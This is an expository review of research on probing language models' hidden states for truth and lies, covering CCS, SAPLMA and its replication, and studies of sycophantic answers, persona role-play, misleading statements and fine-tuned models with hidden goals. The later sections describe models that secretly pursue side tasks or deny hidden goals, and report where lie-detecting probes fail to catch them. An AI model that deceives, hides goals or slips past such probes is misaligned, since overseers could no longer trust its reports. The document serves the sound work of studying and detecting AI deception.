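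Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, and trained CCS probes on the hidden states of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on whether the reviews were positive fell to chance. A substantial number of the probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". When the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion and not the sentiment of the review. The researchers caution that these probes may have detected only whether Alice's word matched the proposed answer, rather than a representation of her beliefs.

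Supervised logistic regression worked well in all these experiments because a random word doesn't help to predict correct labels. CCS doesn't use labels, and it tends to find whatever feature is most prominent. Its consistency rule may contribute little. In Burns and colleagues' tests, a classifier that used only the direction in which the differences between paired hidden states varied most scored 70.1%, about one point less than CCS. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that normalization removes the most prominent difference within the pairs, but the next most prominent need not be knowledge.

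### What labels and logic leave open

Labels stop a probe from tracking irrelevant features such as the words "banana" and "shed", but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that they can't isolate truth either. A probe learns to predict the label, and people can label a sentence reliably only if its truth is uncontroversial. "Barry Bonds is the best baseball player of all time" and "We are morally responsible for our choices" therefore can't go into the training set. On the sentences that remain, "true" coincides with many other properties, including "true and commonly believed", "true and easily verified online" and "accepted by the scientific community". A probe that detected any of these would also pass the test. Wrong labels would make the problem worse by rewarding a probe for detecting one of these properties instead of truth. The Scientific Facts dataset includes a sentence about humans having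 five senses, a claim that is common in textbooks but not clearly true.

Researchers can rule out many of these rivals with better data. An equal mix of affirmative and negated sentences excludes "true and contains no negation", and the probes in the previous section improved as a result. Obscure facts that anyone can look up would exclude "commonly believed", as would well-documented misconceptions. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that better data eliminates some rivals, but argue that it can't eliminate all of them because every label depends on some human method of checking. No labelled sentence can therefore separate "true" from "true according to the best available check". This limit matters little for a tool that flags ordinary factual errors, but it is serious for one meant to judge claims that people can't check.

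CCS avoids this restriction because it can train on sentences that nobody has labelled. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that logical coherence doesn't single out truth. For any statement x and any property P,

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not-x or not-P) = 1,

because the second expression is the negation of the first. If P is "x is commonly believed", probabilities for "x is true and commonly believed" are as coherent as probabilities for x itself.

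The identity proves less about CCS than it seems to, because CCS compares a sentence with its own negation. The negation of "Triesenberg is a city in Liechtenstein" is "Triesenberg is not a city in Liechtenstein", which says nothing about what people believe. Suppose a probe tested both sentences for being "true and commonly believed". The original fails because it is little known, and the negation fails because it is false. Both outputs are 0, so the consistency loss is 1, the largest possible. To follow the identity, the probe would have to apply one test to the original and the opposite test to the negation, so it would have to know which sentence was the negation. Levinstein and Herrmann's other example, "most people believe x", is a stronger alternative to truth. Where people hold a view on x, a majority for x rules out a majority for its negation, so the outputs add up to 1 even when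 the majority is wrong.

Both arguments show that the training data and the losses don't determine which property a probe finds, but they don't show that any particular probe has found the wrong one. The result also depends on which properties the model represents and how prominently. Only tests in which the candidate properties predict different labels can show which one a probe has found.

### A game in which truth and the expected answer coincide

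Jayabahu (2026) reports such a test in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. Jayabahu trained Google's Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning to play a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model earns a reward for reporting the bit correctly to an ally and for giving a rival the opposite value. It answers with a letter, and the code linking letters to values changes on every trial.

On ally trials, the true bit always matches the answer the task prescribes, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. A probe trained only on these trials could be detecting either one. On rival trials the two are opposites, so any score with an AUC of a for the true bit has an AUC of 1 − a for the prescribed answer. The trained model gave a false answer on every rival trial. At the model's last layer, the probe trained on ally trials averaged an AUC of 0.006 for the true bit over three training runs, and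 therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both kinds of trial had an AUC of 1.000 for the true bit on the same hidden states.

The second probe rules out one explanation of the 0.006, that the model had hidden or lost the information. Coinciding labels don't always lead to a reversal. Two other models learned to give rivals the same value whatever the bit was, and their ally-trained probes still ranked the true bit correctly, with AUCs of 0.815 and 0.969. In another experiment, on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were trained with different system prompts. Both were perfect on new ally trials that used the first probe's prompt, but they scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials. Perfect accuracy on the usual kind of test is therefore little evidence of which property a probe has found.

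The experiment supports Levinstein and Herrmann's worry in a narrow setting. The "truth" is a single bit written in the prompt, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of the input, which is very different from judging whether a city is in a country. The mixed training set was also about twice as large and included labelled rival trials, and Jayabahu did not compare training sets of equal size. A linear probe can recover the bit, but the experiment does not show that the model believes or uses it.

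### From information to belief

Even a probe that reliably detects truth might not report what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with a forecaster who relies entirely on an uncle's stock tips. The uncle is always wrong, so the forecaster reverses his tips and is always right, but the forecasts are the opposite of what the uncle believes. A probe can do the same with a language model, because the probe is trained to match the labels, regardless of how the model itself treats the information.

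Levinstein and Herrmann explain what is missing using three conditions that Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023. A pattern in a network represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information to do its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. The forecasts fail the second condition because the uncle buys shares according to his own tips.

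SAPLMA's accuracy is evidence only for the first condition. Interventions on hidden states, such as Marks and Tegmark's, provide evidence about the second, so they are better evidence of representation than any accuracy score.

The third condition is about error, which information alone can't explain. *Use and usability* (2026), a survey of concepts of representation, gives the example of a person wearing prism glasses who reaches to the left for an object on the right. Their internal state carries as much information about the scene as anyone else's, so a measure of information can't identify the mistake. *Representation in large language models* (2025) doesn't require this condition for representation, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support success in a particular task.

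A lie detector, though, must allow for the model being mistaken. If a model has absorbed a misconception, a probe for its beliefs should classify the misconception as true. SAPLMA's training would penalize that classification because its labels record the facts. There is no agreed procedure for labelling the model's beliefs instead, as Farquhar and colleagues also observe.

A probe's output also cannot be read as the model's degree of confidence. If CCS outputs 0.6 and 0.4 for a statement and its negation, the loss is 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001, so training pushes the outputs towards the extremes even when the model is uncertain. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest training and testing probes on games of chance instead. If a prompt describes an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, the correct output for "The ball drawn is purple" is 0.4.

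Levinstein and Herrmann did not conclude from this that language models lack beliefs. Emily Bender and colleagues had described them as "stochastic parrots", and Murray Shanahan had argued that a system that only predicts words can't be sensitive to truth. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a goal with the means of reaching it. An investor may care only about profit and still need accurate beliefs about companies. Tracking truth may similarly help a model predict text, which is close to Azaria and Mitchell's original argument for SAPLMA. Levinstein and Herrmann add that accurate beliefs bring little advantage in some settings, so they treat the question as largely empirical. The journal version of their paper moves this defence ahead of the experiments.

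### False statements and lies

Azaria and Mitchell's title says that the model's internal state "knows when it's lying". In the ordinary sense, a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. The tested models had not asserted most of the sentences in the experiments. OPT generated the rest, but Azaria and Mitchell explain generated falsehoods as errors. A model that guesses a figure it doesn't know is not contradicting a belief. Burns and colleagues hoped that CCS might one day catch models that lie, for example in the board game Diplomacy, but they did not test it on any such models.

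*Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (2026) uses the term "lie detector approach" for searching a model's output for statements that the model internally represents as false. Besides a probe for falsehood, this requires evidence that the model represented a statement as false when making it, and labelled examples of lies for testing the detector.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that such examples are hard to obtain. They focus mainly on strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve something. This excludes errors, as well as falsehoods that a model recognizes but states without intending to deceive. To label an example correctly, a researcher has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. A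 model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be carrying out a trained response, much as an opossum plays dead, without trying to mislead her. A model told to play a secret agent who hides a facility may only be playing a fictional role as instructed.

Prompts can also change what a model appears to believe. If a model says one thing in one context and the opposite in another, it may be lying in the second, or it may be answering honestly from a changed belief. Smith and colleagues consider the simpler target of statements the model believes are untrue, whatever its intentions. Researchers would then not need to establish the model's goal, but they would still need to know what it believed in that context before they could label an example.

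## Replication, model-written text and lies in conversation

Azaria and Mitchell did not publish SAPLMA's code, but they gave it to Servedio and colleagues on request. The code drew the false statements at random without a fixed seed, so Servedio and colleagues could not regenerate the True-False dataset and used the released version. They trained 20 probes at each layer, compared with three in the original experiment.

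Their results nearly match the originals. Llama 2-7b at layer 16 averaged 82.8% against the original 83.0%, and OPT-6.7b at layer 20 averaged 71.1% against 71.0%. Over both models and all five layers, nine of the ten averages came within 1.2 points of the published figures, and the tenth came within 2.2. On the 245 sentences that OPT had generated, the layer 28 probe again reached 64%, or 72% with a tuned threshold. SAPLMA's scores are therefore reproducible, and the remaining dispute is over which kinds of text they hold for.

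### Harder false statements

The replication reused the randomly swapped falsehoods, so it couldn't settle the objection about odd combinations of words. Servedio and colleagues therefore made a second version of the dataset, with false statements to which the language model itself assigns a high probability. They measured this by perplexity,

PP = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁) ),

where N is the number of tokens and P is the probability of each token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. For each true statement, the procedure runs as follows.

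1. Put every other value of the property into the template, and compute the perplexity of each resulting sentence with the model under test.
2. Discard the fact unless the true sentence is among the 10% of candidates with the lowest perplexity. Otherwise the model may simply not know it.
3. Keep only the false sentences with a perplexity below 1.1 times that of the true one. If the true sentence scores 20, the cutoff is 22.
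4. Pick one of the most plausible remaining sentences at random. Each has the weight e⁻ˣ, where x is its perplexity rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

The cutoff matters more than the weights, because no sentence can have more than e ≈ 2.7 times the weight of another. The procedure also removes most of the data. For Llama 2, it leaves 1,570 sentences on five topics, compared with 5,472 in the original. Scientific Facts drops out because it did not come from tables. The table shows the percentage accuracy of probes on Llama 2 at layer 16, each tested on a topic left out of its training.

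| Topic | Sentences in the new set | Original test set | New test set, original training data | New test set, new training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 674 | 91.7 | 89.4 | 93.0 |
| Inventions | 336 | 88.5 | 78.9 | 79.6 |
| Chemical elements | 118 | 70.1 | 68.0 | 66.2 |
| Animals | 116 | 78.8 | 58.4 | 63.2 |
| Companies | 326 | 86.7 | 77.7 | 82.7 |
| Average | | 83.2 | 74.5 | 76.9 |

A probe that detected only mismatched words should do badly on the new sentences, because the false ones often have lower perplexity than the true ones. Yet the probes kept 74% to 81% of their margin over guessing. This is the best evidence so far that SAPLMA's scores do not depend mainly on absurd falsehoods. On OPT, the best average was 64.8%, compared with 71.9% for the same five topics in the replication.

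Animals are the exception, with accuracy falling by 20 points with the original training data, which suggests that implausible sentences had inflated the score. With 116 sentences, the margin of error is about nine points, so 58.4% is hardly distinguishable from guessing. The overall drop may also understate the effect of plausible falsehoods, because step 2 keeps facts that the model seems to know, which should be easier to classify. Servedio and colleagues caution that perplexity is an imperfect guide to this, since it is often similar for sentences a model has and hasn't seen in training.

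### Answers that the models wrote

Servedio and colleagues then studied text written by the models. They asked each model questions from TriviaQA, a collection from 14 quiz websites, repeating each question ten times. They used GPT-4o mini to compare each answer with the reference answer and label it correct or incorrect. They kept only questions that the model got right about half the time, and dropped answers shorter than five tokens.

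SAPLMA nearly failed on these answers. Its best layer averaged 59.4% across the websites for Llama 2 and 58.3% for OPT. The probes were trained on the same kind of answer, with one website left out at a time, so a change in style between training and testing can't be the main explanation. Tuning the threshold didn't help. Probes trained on the True-False dataset also did poorly, and results on two other question collections were similar.

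The selection of questions makes this a hard test. Each question contributes both right and wrong answers, so a probe can't succeed by recognising which questions are difficult. Servedio and colleagues take a mix of right and wrong answers as a sign that the model knows something about the fact. But a model guessing between two plausible names would also be right half the time, and its hidden states would contain no information about which answer was right. The selection also removes questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong, so 59% doesn't estimate how well SAPLMA would do on everything a model writes.

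Labeling errors by GPT-4o mini are a less convincing explanation. If a probe were right 80% of the time, more than a third of the test labels would have to be wrong for its measured accuracy to fall to 59%. Wrong labels in the training data could also have lowered accuracy. The age and size of the two models may matter more, since they date from 2022 and 2023 and have about 7 billion parameters each. There may also be a more basic obstacle. A paper in the *Findings of ACL* for 2026 argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its statement is true.

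### Probes retrained on altered text

When a probe fails on unfamiliar text, either the hidden states no longer separate true from false or the probe has learned a feature that doesn't carry over. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tried to isolate the first possibility. They altered statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, negating them, rearranging them into the word order Yoda uses in *Star Wars*, or translating them into French and Spanish. They then trained a new probe on each altered version and tested it on other sentences with the same alteration. This measures how well the hidden states separate true from false, but not whether a probe trained on the original sentences works on altered ones.

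Haller and colleagues did this with ten models and four datasets, using SAPLMA's architecture, a linear probe and a method that prompts the model to judge each statement. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, all three had an AUC of at least 0.96 on the unaltered True-False dataset. This isn't comparable with SAPLMA's original results, because Haller and colleagues mixed the topics together instead of leaving one out. They used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar a text is, and the AUC fell as perplexity rose. In one model whose training data is public, perplexity was lower for text whose phrases occurred more often in that data (a correlation of −0.69).

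To compare models, Haller and colleagues fit a line to AUC against perplexity and report its slope. For Llama 3.1 8B on the True-False dataset, the main text gives slopes of −0.43 for the linear probe and −0.46 for the SAPLMA-style one, while the appendix tables swap the two values, though the difference is too small to matter. A more serious problem is that the paper calls the slopes standardized but reports values as low as −5.30. A fully standardized slope with one predictor is a correlation, so it can't be below −1. The slopes therefore show the direction of the change, but their size has no clear meaning.

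The decline isn't universal either. With the SAPLMA-style probe, the slopes for Gemma-3 4B are within about one standard error of zero on all four datasets. The decline was steepest for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model tested, so size did not prevent it. Translation also lowered the AUC sharply but barely changed the perplexity, which familiarity alone doesn't explain. Negation affected neither the perplexity nor the AUC of the trained probes. This agrees with the work on balanced training data, which also traced the earlier failure on "not" to the probe rather than the hidden states.

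Even retraining can't fully distinguish a weak signal from a poor probe. Haller and colleagues chose the best layer on the unaltered text and used it for every alteration, although information about misspelled or translated sentences may peak at a different layer. A typo can also damage the name or number that a statement's truth depends on. They measured how much truth information a probe of this kind can recover at a fixed layer, and that amount clearly declines in most of the models.

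### Lies in conversation

In conversation, a model may state a falsehood because an instruction calls for it or the user believes it, even when the model would otherwise answer correctly. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes for ordinary truth detect these falsehoods. They trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with five kinds of statement, covering definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others and on some existing tests of dishonesty.

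But the probes scored only about 0.55 on two new datasets. In one, the model changes its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the other, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects falsehoods, so Ying and colleagues label true statements as lies. On those labels, a probe that tracked literal truth would score near 0 and one that tracked the expected answer would score near 1, so the probes tracked neither reliably.

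The same labels help explain the lowest transfer score in the study. A probe trained on the dishonest-person dataset learns to score true statements as lies, because the dataset reverses the usual definition of a lie. On ordinary statements its AUC was about 0.28, which means it usually ranked false statements as more honest than true ones.

A single linear probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. Poor transfer between two datasets therefore doesn't show that they lack a common truth direction. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues found in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) that truth directions for different tasks are nearly at right angles. Ying and colleagues reply that the ordinary angle is a poor measure, because it counts thousands of dimensions along which hidden states hardly vary. The ordinary angle accounted for 56% of the variation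 in transfer between their datasets, while a version weighted by how much the hidden states vary along each dimension accounted for 98%. But the joint probe was trained on examples from every dataset, so its success doesn't show that it would catch a new kind of lie.

Role-play makes it even harder to say what a truth probe should report. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models for *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. Half came from the default assistant and half from one of 15 personas, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They count a response as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant consistently says, even when it fits the persona.

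They tested eight earlier linear probes, though not SAPLMA. On Llama 3.3 70B, most had an AUC between 0.86 and 0.94 when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, but in that setup the prompt alone reveals the label. When both the true and the false answer followed the persona's prompt, the AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.33 for a probe that relies on the question "Did you lie?" and from 0.86 to 0.44 for one trained on honest and dishonest instructions. It hardly changed for another probe, trained on pairs of true and false replies to identical prompts.

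Von Klinski and colleagues suspected that many probes detect whether an answer follows instructions. In one test, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)" with "[11]". Nearly all the earlier probes scored below 0.4, ranking false answers that followed the instruction above true ones that didn't. The researchers then trained a new probe on true and false statements, their negations, and questions where the prompt demands the wrong answer. It scored 0.976 when both answers followed the persona's prompt. It also scored perfectly on the bracket test, but that result is less informative because they had designed the training data to remove that confusion.

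The format of the text matters too. A probe trained on the simple statements used by Marks and Tegmark and by Bürger and colleagues scored 0.61 on the shared persona prompts. It scored 0.89 when the same statements were placed in a chat and the hidden state was taken from the token that ends the reply.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, asked how much probes would benefit from a much larger and more varied training set. They collected 163,016 transcripts and used up to 152,980 of them to train probes. In most of the transcripts, earlier text shows whether the final statement is false. They then tested the probes in new settings. On two collections of tasks in which an AI agent secretly pursues a side task, the best AUCs were 0.987 and 0.980, and on the first collection performance was still improving at the largest training size.

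They also tested lies that nobody could identify from the transcript. Eight fine-tuned models had hidden goals and denied them when asked. The probes' AUC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two more, and 0.63 for the last. The probes had therefore learned more from their training data than how to detect contradictions visible in the text. But the model's own probabilities of admitting or denying the lie in reply to a follow-up question worked about as well, with a median AUC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probes.

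One of these models pursued its goal only when the prompt marked the user as a business customer. The probe caught 94% of the false denials made to business customers, at a false-positive rate of 2%, but only 2% of those made to free-tier customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's free-tier persona may "believe" it has no hidden goal.

### Misleading statements that are not false

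Tom-Felix Berger, in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested whether truth probes also catch deception that involves no false statements. Berger gave each of 97 questions an honest answer, a lie and a misleading answer that isn't false. For example, the misleading answer to a question about what industry Broadcom operates in is that it originally manufactured LEDs. The probes were trained on the True-False dataset, but read the outputs of ten attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) instead of a layer's hidden state.

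On three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probes flagged 79% to 84% of lies but only 47% to 57% of misleading answers. They also flagged 18% to 28% of honest answers. When Berger trained and tested the probes on answers together with their questions, they flagged 64% to 83% of misleading answers and 5% to 19% of honest ones.

Berger suggests that false statements are more recognisable as deceptive in a dialogue. The probes may instead be detecting whether an answer fits its question. For example, one misleading reply to a question about what a hippopotamus eats describes the prey of African predators, which doesn't answer the question. A test with irrelevant but harmless replies would help distinguish the two explanations.

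### Why the results differ

The widest gap is between SAPLMA's 59% on quiz answers and the near-perfect AUCs on agents' hidden side tasks. The two results use different measures and also concern different kinds of falsehood. Servedio and colleagues tested errors on questions where the model is uncertain, while Hollinsworth and colleagues wanted cases where the model says something it believes is false. A probe can detect the second kind and still miss errors that come from ignorance. Hollinsworth and colleagues also used far more training data, probes that combine several layers, and much larger models, including one with 397 billion parameters. Their probes did much worse on the smallest models, so size probably explains part of the gap, but neither study separates the effect of size from that of the other differences.

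Haller and colleagues attribute the probes' failures to fragile hidden states, while Ying and colleagues attribute such failures to probes failing to find a general direction. Both explanations can be right. Ying and colleagues used well-formed text, and their probes separated the labels almost perfectly within each dataset. Haller and colleagues damaged or translated the text, which may have weakened the signal itself. This difference in text could also explain why larger models gave better results on agents' side tasks while the largest Llama model declined most steeply on altered statements.

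The role-play results also depend on whose view counts as the truth. If a flat-earther persona says that the Earth is flat, von Klinski and colleagues label it a lie because the default assistant would disagree. Ying and colleagues would label the same sentence honest in the dataset with the dishonest-person prompt, because the user expects a falsehood. A probe that gave the sentence the same score in both settings would be right in only one of the studies.
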